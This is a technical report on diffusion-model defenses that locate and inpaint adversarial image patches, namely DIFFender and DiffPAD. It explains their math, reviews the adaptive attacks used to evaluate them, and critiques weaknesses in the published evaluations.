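# Diffusion models that find and repaint adversarial patches, and how to test their robustness

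## Background: patches, diffusion models and adaptive attacks

An adversarial patch is a localized region of an image whose pixels an attacker sets freely to make a machine-learning model err. An attacker can print a patch and stick it on a stop sign or a pair of glasses, so patches are a more practical threat to real-world cameras than attacks that alter every pixel of a digital file. One family of defenses tries to remove the patch before the image reaches the classifier. A localization stage computes a mask, a binary map of the pixels that the defense labels as the patch. A restoration stage then fills the masked region with generated content, a process called inpainting.

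The defenses in this report use a diffusion model, a neural network that generates images by removing noise in steps, both to find the patch and to repaint it. Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) introduced *DIFFender*, which they believe is the first diffusion-based defense against patches. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) followed with *DiffPAD*, which needs no text prompts. Both groups report high robust accuracy, the share of attacked test images that the classifier still labels correctly. How meaningful that figure is depends almost entirely on the attack used to measure it, and strong attacks on these defenses are hard to build.

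### The patch threat model

Let x be the clean image, δ the content of the patch, and A a map that equals 1 on the patch pixels and 0 elsewhere. The attacked image is

xₐ = (1 − A) ⊙ x + A ⊙ δ

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Inside the patch nothing of the original survives, and outside it nothing changes. (Fu and colleagues use this formula but describe A in words as the region outside the patch. Anyone reimplementing their method should follow the formula.)

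Most research on adversarial examples instead assumes an attacker who may change every pixel, but each one only slightly, for instance by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an image of 299 × 299 pixels, a patch of 42 × 42 covers about 2% of the area. Per colour channel, the whole-image attacker can produce a change with a Euclidean length of at most 0.031 × 299 ≈ 9.3, while the patch attacker can reach 42. A defense that works because the perturbation is faint therefore can't rely on this against a patch.

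The formula doesn't specify which maps A the attacker may choose, so a test has to specify the size, shape and number of patches, and who picks the position. The four attacks that Kang and colleagues used against DIFFender differ mostly in who picks the position.

AdvP comes from Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*. They optimize one universal patch p that should push any image towards a target class ŷ:

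p̂ = argmaxₚ E[ log Pr(ŷ | paste(p, x, l, t)) ]

The expectation is over random images x, locations l and transformations t such as rotation and scaling. In their demonstration, a network classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed a printed sticker beside the banana, the same network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. They could also make the patch resemble a tie-dye pattern while keeping much of its effect.

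*LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) optimizes the patch pixels with a loss that raises the target class's score and lowers the score of the class currently on top. The basic version fits the patch to one image and one location, and moving the patch by a single pixel restores the original label. A second version draws a random image and location at each step so that the patch transfers across them. With pixel values confined to the valid range, these transferable patches made the target class the top prediction in 74.1% of trials.

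*Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (GDPA; Li and Ji, 2021) trains a generator network that takes an image and outputs both the patch's coordinates and its pattern. Moving a patch by whole pixels is not differentiable, so GDPA lets the mask take values between 0 and 1 and interpolates between neighbouring pixels, which lets gradients reach the coordinates. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a GDPA patch covering 1% of the pixels succeeded 96.3% of the time, compared with 89.2% for LaVAN in the same comparison.

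RHDE, the attack in *Adversarial Sticker* (Wei, Guo and Yu, 2021), keeps the content of an ordinary cartoon-like sticker fixed and searches for the position and rotation at which it makes a face-recognition model fail. The search is an evolutionary algorithm that needs only the model's output scores. It exploits the tendency of successful positions to cluster together. When the researchers tried every allowed position on 1,000 images from each of two face datasets, they found this clustering in over 96% of the faces for which any position worked.

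These attacks differ widely in strength. When Kang and colleagues tested them on an undefended Inception-v3 classifier, it correctly classified 0% of the images under AdvP, 8.2% under LaVAN, 39.8% under RHDE and 64.8% under GDPA. High accuracy against GDPA is therefore weaker evidence that a defense works than the same accuracy against AdvP.

### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model learns to reverse a fixed process that turns images into noise. In the version by Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, which DiffPAD builds on, the process has 1,000 steps. Step t mixes in Gaussian noise of variance βₜ, and β rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Write αₜ = 1 − βₜ, and let ᾱₜ be the product of all the α values up to step t. Then one can jump from the clean image x₀ to any step directly:

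xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε, with ε drawn from a standard Gaussian.

On this schedule the image has weight 0.95 and the noise 0.32 at step 100. At step 500 the weights are 0.28 and 0.96, and at step 1,000 the image's weight is below 0.01.

The network, ε_θ, takes a noisy image and the step number and estimates the noise in the image. To train it, Ho and colleagues draw a training image, a random step and a noise sample, combine them using the formula above, and reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖² by gradient descent.

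Solving the noising formula for x₀, with the network's output in place of the true noise, gives an estimate of the clean image from a single network call:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)) / √ᾱₜ

The quality of this one-step estimate depends heavily on t. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8 (on a scale from −1 to 1), the true noise on it is 0.5, and the network predicts 0.4. At step 100, the estimate is 0.83. At step 500, the same error of 0.1 gives 1.14, which is outside the valid range. DIFFender still uses one-step estimates from heavily noised images during localization because they take little compute.

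To get a sharp image one repeats a smaller step, from t down to 1:

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · (xₜ − βₜ/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)) + σₜ z

Here z is fresh Gaussian noise (zero at the last step) and σₜ sets its size. *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) explains that this amounts to predicting the clean image, then sampling a slightly less noisy image consistent with both the prediction and the current xₜ. At step 100, the mean of that sample gives the prediction a weight of about 0.02 and the current image about 0.98. Any single prediction therefore has little influence on the image, and later predictions can correct earlier ones.

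The full sequence of calls is the denoising chain. A defense that contains one is awkward to attack because the same input yields a different output on every run, and the attacker has to differentiate through every call.

### DiffPure: noise, denoise, classify

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned the denoising chain into a defense called DiffPure. Their procedure adds noise to the whole attacked image up to a chosen time t* (with time rescaled to run from 0 to 1), runs the chain from t* back to 0, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. The noising step is the formula from the previous section with the attacked image in place of the clean one:

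x(t*) = √α(t*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε

α(t) in their notation corresponds to ᾱₜ above. This method, called diffusion purification, does not require retraining the classifier or the diffusion model, and it assumes no particular attack.

The choice of t* is a compromise. Nie and colleagues prove that as noise accumulates, the distributions of attacked and clean images can only move closer together, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This favours a large t*, though the theorem gives no guarantee for any individual image. They also bound the distance between the purified image and the clean original by the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*. This favours a small t*, because too much noise erases the object along with the attack. An intermediate value can work for faint perturbations, but Kang and colleagues found that none works for patches. Later attacks, including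 those in *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024), have also greatly reduced DiffPure's measured robustness to small perturbations.

### White-box attacks and gradient masking

The strongest attacks on image classifiers follow gradients. The attacker computes how the classifier's loss changes with each pixel they control, changes those pixels slightly to make an error more likely, and repeats this hundreds of times. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses a white-box setting, in which the attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights and knows the full defense. The attacker knows the distribution of the defense's random numbers, but not the values it will draw at test time. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defense it targets.

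Gradient masking is apparent robustness caused by gradients that are wrong, vanishing or too noisy to guide the attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner take the term from work by Papernot and colleagues in 2017 and trace the problem to non-differentiable or numerically unstable operations, randomness, and long sequences of network evaluations in which gradients vanish or explode. Diffusion-based patch defenses combine all three, in the threshold that produces the mask, the injected noise and the denoising chain. These components can mask gradients even if nobody added them to frustrate attackers.

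Masked gradients were a common problem in 2018. Nine defenses at that year's ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and seven of them depended on masked gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

They also list symptoms that a tester can check for. Gradient-free attacks may beat gradient-based ones, random search may find failures that gradient descent misses, or an attack with no limit on distortion may still fall short of 100% success. For a patch defense, the natural version of this last check is to let the patch cover the entire image. If many images are still classified correctly, the attack is broken.

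### BPDA, the straight-through estimator and EOT

Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, is the remedy that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced for operations without a useful derivative. Let g be the defense and f the classifier's loss. The attacker runs the real g forward but substitutes something simple for its derivative on the way back. If g(x) is close to x, the identity will do:

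∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

Suppose g rounds a pixel to the nearest 0.1 and the loss is f(u) = u². At x = 0.43 the rounded value is 0.4, and the true derivative of f(g(x)) is 0 because a tiny change in x does not alter the rounding. BPDA treats the rounding as the identity in the backward pass, which gives a gradient of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the attacker increases x. This approximation should be used only in the backward pass. When the authors also used it in the forward pass, the attack became many times weaker or failed.

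A defense that repaints a patch is meant to greatly change exactly the pixels that the attacker controls. On those pixels g(x) should not be close to x, as the condition requires, so the identity is a doubtful stand-in for the defense. The alternative is to compute the full gradient by differentiating through every step of the defense itself.

The straight-through estimator treats a hard threshold as the identity when computing gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner credit it to Bengio and colleagues in 2013 and regard its use in attacks as a special case of BPDA. For a mask pixel m that depends on a difference score d and a threshold τ:

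forward: m = 1 if d > τ, otherwise 0; backward: ∂m/∂d = 1

With τ = 0.5 and d = 0.48, the pixel is outside the mask and the true derivative is 0, so the attacker can't tell from the derivative that raising d by just over 0.02 would put the pixel inside. With the estimator, the derivative is 1, and the optimization can push d away from the threshold.

Expectation over transformation, or EOT, deals with randomness by averaging gradients over N random runs of the defense:

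∇ₓ E[f(g(x; ε))] = E[∇ₓ f(g(x; ε))] ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(g(x; εᵢ))

If four runs give derivatives of +3, −1, +2 and 0 for a pixel, the average is +1. An attacker who used only the second run would move the pixel the wrong way. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced this averaging, called expectation over transformation (EOT), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. The classifier labeled their 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. AdvP averages over patch positions in the same way. Other attacks average over the noise inside a defense, and "we used EOT" in a paper on patches can refer to either kind of averaging. Kang and colleagues attacked DIFFender with BPDA and EOT, using EOT to average over the diffusion noise and a straight-through estimator at the thresholds.

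### What happened to earlier patch-removal defenses

Defenses that find and suppress patches are older than diffusion models, and their record explains why tests with ready-made patches are no longer convincing. Digital watermarking, a 2018 method by Jamie Hayes, looks for the patch in a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the classifier's output. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) damps regions where brightness changes abruptly, since patches tend to be full of high-frequency detail. The saliency approach had a weakness from the start, because the gradients of a fooled network, as Karmon and colleagues observed, often fail to single out the patch and sometimes hardly register it.

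Kang and colleagues attacked several such defenses with BPDA, using 512 ImageNet images that the undefended classifier labels correctly. The figures below are for Inception-v3.

| Defense | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, AdvP | Robust accuracy, LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Digital watermarking | 87.1% | 1.2% | 9.4% |
| Local gradients smoothing | 87.9% | 55.5% | 50.4% |
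| Jedi (finds patches by their high entropy) | 92.2% | 67.6% | 20.3% |
| DiffPure | 65.2% | 10.5% | 15.2% |

Watermarking gives almost no protection once the attacker accounts for it. Jedi appears to work fairly well against one attack and poorly against the other, so testing with a single attack method is not enough either. The developers of a competing defense reported these numbers, and an attack that relies on approximate gradients can miss failures that a better one would find, so the 55.5% for gradient smoothing may well overstate its robustness.

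A certified defense proves that, for a given image and a stated limit on the patch, no patch within the limit can change the label. *PatchCleanser* (2021) is an example. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under every attack that the limit allows. An empirical defense has only test results to support it, and its robust accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound on its accuracy under the strongest attack. Certificates for diffusion purification exist, but Kassis and colleagues point out that they cover only restricted cases, such as small perturbations in Euclidean distance, and need thousands of random samples per image. DIFFender and DiffPAD are empirical defenses, so their published robust accuracies are upper bounds.

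## How DIFFender locates and repaints a patch

DIFFender came out of an attempt to use DiffPure against patches. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the DIFFender paper, reports results from that attempt at four noise ratios, where 0.5 means halfway through the noising process. The patch survives denoising at 0.15 and 0.5, while the scene loses its overall structure at 0.7 and 0.9.

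### An anomaly at intermediate noise

At an intermediate ratio, most of the image came back recognizable, but the patch region did not denoise properly, and two denoised versions of the same image differed most inside it. DIFFender calls this Adversarial Anomaly Perception. Although denoising does not remove the patch, comparing two or more denoised versions can show where it is. DIFFender sets the ratio to 0.5.

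The formula for the one-step estimate helps to explain where the disagreement comes from. Substituting the noising formula into it gives

x̂₀ = x₀ + r · (ε − ε̂), with r = √(1 − ᾱₜ) / √ᾱₜ

Here x₀ is the image before noising, patch included, ε is the added noise and ε̂ is the network's estimate of it. If one subtracts two estimates made from the same image with different noise, x₀ cancels:

x̂₁ − x̂₂ = r · [(ε₁ − ε̂₁) − (ε₂ − ε̂₂)]

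Only the network's errors remain, multiplied by r, so a region stands out when the network separates the added noise poorly from the original image content. Halfway through the schedule of Ho and colleagues, r is about 3.4. DIFFender uses Stable Diffusion, a publicly available text-to-image model with a different schedule, so its r differs somewhat.

Wei and colleagues suggest two reasons why patches cause this trouble. An optimized patch is far more complex than the noise in ordinary photographs. A meaningful sticker may look natural in itself but sit where no such object belongs. In both cases, the patch falls outside the distribution of natural images that the model has learned.

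The DIFFender paper presents this explanation as likely, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper includes difference maps for example ImageNet images, in which the patch stands out clearly. These maps support the observation, but they don't separate the two proposed causes or show that the effect depends on the patch being adversarial. A good control would be a harmless square of random noise, or an ordinary photograph pasted in an odd place. If those stand out just as strongly, DIFFender detects unusual content, and an attacker might evade it by making a patch look usual. The main experiments include no such control. They also don't measure how much the estimated masks overlap with the true ones, so the evidence on how well localization works is indirect and comes from classification accuracy.

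### From two predictions to a mask

The localization stage resembles the mask-making step of DiffEdit, a method for editing images with text. DiffEdit has to work out which part of an image an instruction concerns. As *InstructEdit* (2023) explains, it runs the diffusion model under two captions and contrasts the predictions. With "a horse in a field" and "a zebra in a field", for example, the two predictions should differ on the animal and roughly agree on the grass. *Optimisation-Based Multi-Modal Semantic Image Editing* (2023) writes a mask of this kind as

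m = (1/n) Σᵢ |ε_θ(x, c_edit, sᵢ) − ε_θ(x, c_orig, sᵢ)|

where c_edit and c_orig are the two captions and sᵢ is the random seed of run i. Both predictions in a run share a seed, so only the caption can make them differ.

DIFFender compares predictions made with a localization prompt, such as the single word "adversarial", to those made with empty text. It works on latents, the smaller arrays of numbers that Stable Diffusion's encoder compresses images into. A decoder turns a denoised latent back into an image. At the model's usual resolution, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid with four channels. Each cell stands for 8 × 8 pixels, so a patch covering 5% of the image spans about 14 × 14 cells.

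The procedure in the extended version is as follows:

1. Encode the attacked image and add noise up to the ratio 0.5.
2. Predict the clean latent in one step, once with the localization prompt and once with empty text.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two predictions and sum it over the channels.
4. Do this m = 3 times, average the results and normalize them.
5. Set cells above a threshold θ to 1 and the rest to 0.
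6. Smooth the result with a Gaussian filter, then dilate it, which means extending the marked area outwards at its edges.

One-step predictions from a half-noised image are blurry, but Wei and colleagues found that the differences between these predictions still reveal the patch. Making two predictions in each of three repetitions takes six network calls, while running a full denoising chain of T steps for every prediction would take 6T calls.

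The two papers describe the third step differently. Kang and colleagues write the map as an average of signed differences:

M̂ = Binarize( (1/m) Σᵢ (xₐⁱ − x_bⁱ) )

where xₐ and x_b are the predictions with the prompt and with empty text. The extended version repeats this formula but adds in words that the differences are absolute ones between latents. The results can be far apart. Suppose that one cell of one channel gives differences of +0.9, −0.8 and +0.2 in three runs. The signed average is 0.1, which looks like agreement. The average of the absolute values is 0.63. In a region where the predictions disagree at random, signed differences tend to cancel, and more repetitions make the cancellation more complete. The absolute version therefore fits the observed anomaly better. Anyone who reimplements the defense should check the released code on this point, because an attack on the signed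 map would optimize against a different mask.

### A worked example

Take a map of 4 × 4 cells with a patch on the four cells in the middle. After the sum over channels and the average over three runs, let the differences be

```
0.2  0.3  0.2  0.1
0.3  1.6  1.9  0.4
0.2  0.9  2.1  0.5
0.1  0.3  0.4  0.2
```

The paper does not spell out the normalization in a formula, but a common choice is to rescale the map so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest 1. *DM-Align* (2024), another text-guided editing method, rescales its difference map to this range and puts the threshold at 0.5. Here that means subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 2:

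```
0.05  0.10  0.05  0.00
0.10  0.75  0.90  0.15
0.05  0.40  1.00  0.20
0.00  0.10  0.15  0.05
```

A threshold of 0.5 puts three of the four patch cells in the mask. The fourth, at 0.40, stays out, so a quarter of the patch would remain in the image without further processing.

Smoothing repairs this. A small Gaussian filter replaces each cell with a weighted average in which the cell itself has weight 4/16, its four direct neighbours 2/16 each and its four diagonal neighbours 1/16 each. The missed cell has two direct neighbours and one diagonal neighbour in the mask, so its new value is 5/16 ≈ 0.31. The three marked cells come out between 0.44 and 0.50, and no cell outside the patch exceeds 0.19. Smoothing leaves intermediate values, so the implementation has to threshold once more, and a cut-off of 0.25 now selects exactly the four patch cells. Dilation by one cell up, down, left and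 right gives the final mask:

```
0  1  1  0
1  1  1  1
1  1  1  1
0  1  1  0
```

The mask now extends beyond the patch on every side. Wei and colleagues want this margin because it helps the repainted area blend in. On a 64 × 64 grid, a one-cell margin adds little area to the mask.

The example also shows two weaknesses in the procedure. Smoothing does little for a patch cell with few marked neighbours. Because the rescaling depends on the largest value in the image, one very high value also lowers the normalized values of all the other cells. If the cell at 2.1 had been 4.1, the other three patch cells would have had normalized values of 0.38, 0.45 and 0.20, and all three would have fallen below the first threshold.

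### Restoration

The restoration stage uses the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion. Its denoising network has five input channels beyond the usual four. In the standard design, one carries the mask and four carry a latent of the image with the masked part blanked out. Starting from noise, the network fills the masked region with content that fits its surroundings, guided by a second prompt such as "clean". If the mask covers the whole patch, the attacker's pixels don't directly affect the result, unlike in DiffPure, where denoising starts from them.

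Restoration runs all T steps, so it takes most of the time. Wei and colleagues point out that a deployed system could run it only when localization detects a patch. They argue that attacks are rare in practice and most images would need only the faster localization stage, so they describe DIFFender as several times more efficient than DiffPure. This saving disappears in a robustness test because every image carries a patch.

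The shortcut also needs a rule for what counts as a detection. The rescaling in the example always makes the largest value 1, so any threshold below 1 marks at least one cell, even on a clean image. A minimum mask size or a threshold on the raw differences would solve this. False alarms do not appear to be rare in the published results. In one test, Wei and colleagues set the masked pixels to zero instead of repainting them. Accuracy on clean images was 86.3%, compared with 100% for the undefended Inception-v3 classifier. An empty mask would leave the image unchanged, so localization must have marked something on at least 13.7% of the clean images, unless resizing alone changed some labels.

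### Prompt tuning

Words like "adversarial" and "clean" are imprecise prompts for a model trained on image captions, so Wei and colleagues replace each prompt with 16 vectors learned by gradient descent. Each vector has the same length as the model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. With 768 numbers per vector, the two prompts together have 2 × 16 × 768 = 24,576 adjustable values, a tiny fraction of the number that retraining the model would adjust. The training set is eight images, all attacked with AdvP, with patches covering 5% of each image.

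The tuning minimizes the sum of three losses, without weights. The first compares the estimated mask M̂ with the true mask M:

L_CE = −Σᵢ Mᵢ log M̂ᵢ

A patch pixel with an estimated value of 0.9 adds 0.11 to this loss, and one with 0.2 adds 1.61. A hard mask value of 0 on a patch pixel would make the loss infinite, so the tuning presumably uses the continuous map before thresholding. Pixels outside the patch have Mᵢ = 0 and add nothing, whatever their estimated value. As written, the loss penalizes missed patch pixels but not pixels wrongly marked as patch, so a mask over the entire image would have a loss of zero.

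The other two losses discourage such a mask because they compare the restored image with the clean original, and repainting more of the scene usually makes the two less alike. One is the sum of absolute pixel differences, |xᵣ − x|. The other, d, compares a neural network's activations for the two images. It normalizes the activations at each of several layers, takes weighted squared differences and averages them over all positions. Two images with slightly different textures can have a large pixel difference but a small d.

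To train the restoration prompt with these two losses, the developers had to backpropagate through the restoration chain or an approximation of it. An attacker who wants the full gradient must backpropagate through the same chain, but to the patch pixels instead of the prompt.

### Which stage does the work

Wei and colleagues removed parts of DIFFender one at a time and measured accuracy again on 512 images. The figures below are for Inception-v3.

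| Variant | No attack | AdvP | LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DIFFender | 91.4% | 88.3% | 71.9% |
| No restoration (masked pixels set to zero) | 86.3% | 84.0% | 66.8% |
| Empty prompts | 89.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |
| Manual prompts ("adversarial", "clean") | 87.3% | 77.9% | 68.2% |
| Tuned without the mask loss | 91.8% | 76.2% | 66.0% |
| Tuned without the pixel loss | 88.3% | 87.1% | 69.5% |
| Tuned without the feature loss d | 90.2% | 87.1% | 69.1% |

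Most of DIFFender's accuracy gain comes from locating the patch. Finding it and painting it black raises accuracy under AdvP from 0% to 84.0%. Filling the area with generated content instead adds another 4.3 points, or about 22 of the 512 images. On Swin-S, a transformer-based classifier, the generated content adds even less, raising accuracy from 92.2% to 94.5%.

The restoration stage helps about as much without an attack as with one, adding 5.1 points both on clean images and under LaVAN. This suggests that repainting helps the classifier mainly by restoring parts of the scene that the mask removed, which is also Wei and colleagues' main explanation. They also say that the randomness of a long denoising chain helps against adaptive attacks. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, because skipping restoration removes both the repainted content and the randomness. If randomness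 accounts for part of the gain, an attack that properly averages over the noise could reduce that gain.

The prompt tuning results also suggest that the mask matters most. Tuning improves accuracy under AdvP by 10.4 points over the manual prompts. Without the mask loss, accuracy falls to 76.2%, almost the same as with empty prompts, so nearly the whole gain depends on training the model to locate the patch. Dropping either of the other losses lowers accuracy by only 1.2 points, or about six images.

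Part of this gain is specific to the attack used for tuning. Under LaVAN, which was not among the attacks in the eight training images, tuning adds 3.7 points over the manual prompts, about a third of what it adds under AdvP. The LaVAN figure is a better guide to how DIFFender performs against an unfamiliar patch.

The wording of the manual prompts seems to matter little. Under AdvP, "adversarial" and "clean" beat empty text by 1.5 points, or about eight images, which is within the sampling error for a test of this size.

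If the empty-prompt variant uses empty text for both predictions, its 76.4% accuracy implies that the two predictions start from different noise, at least in this variant. If they started from the same noisy latent, they would be identical and the difference map would be zero everywhere. The defense would then have no way to find the patch, and accuracy would be close to the undefended 0%. The extended paper's reference to "each pair of noisy inputs" fits this explanation, although an earlier passage describes applying both prompts to a single noisy image. Different noise would be an important departure from DiffEdit, because random disagreement alone would be enough to find most AdvP patches, without any help from language. An attacker's reimplementation that shares the noise between the two predictions could therefore produce quite different masks from those of the real defense.

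All of these accuracies come from attacks that use approximate gradients. A stronger attack might lower some rows more than others, so the ranking of the components is less certain than it appears in the table. If Wei and colleagues reused patches optimized against the full pipeline, they did not test the reduced variants against attacks designed for them, and the accuracies of those variants are more likely to be too high. Still, the gap between 0% and 84.0% is so much larger than the others that an attack on DIFFender should probably start with the mask.

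### The infrared version

Wei and colleagues also adapted DIFFender to thermal cameras, where an attacker can wear insulating material to hide from a pedestrian detector. Stable Diffusion's training data contains few infrared images, so they trained one extra embedding for the infrared style on ten such images and attached it to the prompts. They also added two losses that penalize uneven temperatures and errors along edges.

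They tested this version on 128 images in which the detector YOLOv3 reliably finds pedestrians. Without the changes, DIFFender made the detector miss 42.2% of the pedestrians even when there was no attack. The adapted version reduced this to 7.0%, and it cut the success rates of two infrared patch attacks from 84.4% to 14.8% and from 89.1% to 10.2%. Wei and colleagues describe no adaptive version of either attack, so these numbers are weaker evidence than the AdvP results above. The printed formula for the temperature loss may have a sign error, which is worth checking before reimplementing it. The formula adds a measure of structural similarity between the restored and clean images to a quantity that the tuning minimizes, which would reward restorations that look less like the original.

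## How DiffPAD and DisPatch use reconstruction

DIFFender finds a patch by comparing several denoised predictions of an image. DiffPAD and DisPatch, a 2025 defense for object detectors, instead use a diffusion model to rebuild the whole image and compare the result with the original. The pixels that change most mark the suspected patch. This works only if the model rebuilds ordinary scenery well and patches badly. DiffPAD discards fine detail before the reconstruction, while DisPatch hides half of the image at a time.

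### Shrinking and restoring the image

Fu and colleagues wanted a stronger disturbance than diffusion noise alone. Image compression was already known to weaken patch attacks, which suggests that patches depend on detail that is lost when the resolution changes. DiffPAD therefore begins by shrinking the attacked image by a factor of four in each direction, using bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones. A 256 × 256 image becomes 64 × 64, and a patch covering 5% of it shrinks from about 57 pixels across to 14.

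An existing diffusion model, without any retraining, then restores the original resolution in 20 network calls. At each step the network predicts the clean image x̂₀, as in any denoising chain. Before moving on, DiffPAD corrects this prediction so that it agrees with the small image y. The corrected prediction x̃₀ solves

x̃₀ = argminₓ ‖y − H(x)‖² + ηₜ‖x − x̂₀‖², where ηₜ = σ²ᾱₜ / (1 − ᾱₜ)

H is the shrinking operation, and σ = 0.001 is the assumed noise level in y. The first term penalizes an image that does not shrink back to y, and the second penalizes departures from the network's prediction. At step 100, ηₜ is about 0.00001, so the first term dominates. Fu and colleagues use a closed-form solution based on Fourier transforms, so this correction needs no iterative search.

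For example, suppose that H simply averaged blocks of 4 × 4 pixels. If a block has the value 0.6 in y and the network's predictions for it average 0.5, the correction adds about 0.1 to each of the sixteen pixels. The corrected block takes its average from the input and the variation among its pixels from the diffusion model.

Clear sky has little detail to lose, so the model reconstructs it almost unchanged. A patch full of abrupt colour changes loses much of its pattern, and the model fills in detail more typical of photographs. Grass and fur also contain fine detail, so their reconstructions will probably have some error too.

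Because the small image guides every step, DiffPAD does not need a counterpart to DiffPure's compromise noise level t*.

### From restoration error to a square mask

DiffPAD next subtracts the restored image from the attacked one and computes the mean squared error E. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Supplementary Materials for DiffPAD*, list the constants for the steps that follow. If the error is below 62, DiffPAD treats the image as clean. Otherwise it sets a threshold that rises with the error:

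τ = 0.066 · E + 14.90

DiffPAD estimates the patch's area as the number of pixels whose difference exceeds τ. It then slides a square window of this area over the image and counts the pixels inside it whose difference exceeds a lower, fixed threshold of 9. The window position with the highest count becomes the mask.

These constants only make sense for pixel values from 0 to 255. The printed formula for τ also appears to be missing a square. The text describes a mean squared error, but the formula divides the unsquared norm ‖x̂ᵃ − xᵃ‖ by the number of values d. For a 256 × 256 colour image, d is 196,608, so the result can't exceed 255/√d ≈ 0.58. Every image would then fall below 62 and pass as clean, so a reimplementation needs to square the norm.

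In this example with invented numbers, a 10 × 10 greyscale image has a 3 × 3 patch. The grid shows the pixel differences in and around the patch, and each of the 75 pixels outside the grid changes by 5.

```
 5   6  10   7   5
 8  52  61  40   6
 5  70  18  66  11
 7  45  58  63   9
 5   6   8   5   5
```

The squared differences add up to 29,624, so E is about 296 and τ = 0.066 × 296.24 + 14.90 ≈ 34.5. Eight pixels exceed this threshold, but the patch pixel in the centre, at 18, does not. The square root of 8 is 2.83, so the nearest whole-pixel window has a side of 3 pixels.

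Eleven pixels exceed the lower threshold of 9, including two just outside the patch. A window exactly over the patch contains nine of these pixels. Moving it one pixel up, down, left or right reduces the count to six or seven. DiffPAD therefore masks the whole patch, including the pixel that the first threshold missed. Rounding the side down to 2 would leave five of the nine patch pixels unmasked. Fu and colleagues do not state a rounding rule, but a one-pixel difference matters much less at realistic sizes.

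The rule for τ also has a limit on the patch area it can handle. Suppose that a patch covers a fraction a of the image, that each of its pixels changes by D, and that nothing else changes. Then E = aD², and the patch pixels count only if

D > 0.066 · aD² + 14.90

For a patch covering 5% of the image, any D from 16 to 255 satisfies this. For a patch covering more than about 25%, no value of D does, and the estimated area is zero. Real errors vary from pixel to pixel, so the failure would be more gradual, but the rule suits small patches.

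### Repainting with the same model

DiffPAD blanks the chosen window in the full-resolution attacked image and runs the diffusion model a second time. The minimization is the same as before, except that H now blanks the window instead of shrinking the image. Let K be 1 on the pixels to keep and 0 inside the window, and let y be the blanked image. The solution is

x̃₀ = (K ⊙ y + ηₜ x̂₀) / (K + ηₜ)

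with the division done pixel by pixel. (Fu and colleagues write M for K, but it is the complement of the mask as defined here.) Inside the window K is 0, and the formula returns x̂₀, the network's own prediction. Outside it, the result is almost exactly the input pixel. If the input pixel is 0.6 and the network predicts 0.2, the correction returns 0.600 at step 100. At step 1, where ηₜ reaches 0.01, it returns 0.596.

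The input image thus enters the computation at every reverse step. The next, slightly less noisy image depends on x̃₀, so each network call works with the real surroundings of the window and can adjust the new content to them. The small image, including the patch, enters the earlier super-resolution run in the same way. To compute the full gradient, an attacker must differentiate through the corrections in both runs as well as the network calls.

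The output is closer to the clean image than the attacked image is. For AdvP patches on the ConvNeXt classifier, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel accuracy, rises from 21.25 to 26.38 decibels, which means the mean squared error falls by a factor of about 3.3. Jedi reaches 22.77 decibels in the same test.

### The theorem behind the threshold

Fu and colleagues motivate the threshold with a theorem about patch size. Let xᶜ be the clean image, xᵃ the attacked one and x̂ᵃ its purified version. Let |A| be the number of patch pixels and c a bound on how much the attacker changes them. With probability at least 1 − ξ,

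‖x̂ᵃ − xᶜ‖ ≤ c|A| + γC + √(e^γ − 1) · C_ξ

where γ is the sum of the noise variances β over the whole process. The constant C bounds the size of the network's output, which the theorem assumes to satisfy ‖ε_θ(xₜ)‖ ≤ C√(1 − ᾱₜ). The last factor depends on the image size d:

C_ξ = √(2d + 4√(d log(1/ξ)) + 4 log(1/ξ))

The proof adapts an argument by Nie and colleagues for small perturbations. Fu and colleagues split the reverse process into a linear part and the network's contribution. The linear part returns the attacked image plus Gaussian noise, whose length a standard inequality bounds by the last term. The assumption on the network's output gives the middle term. What remains is the distance between the attacked and clean images, which is at most c|A|. Adding this distance once more bounds the quantity that DiffPAD can actually measure:

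‖x̂ᵃ − xᵃ‖ ≤ 2c|A| + γC + √(e^γ − 1) · C_ξ

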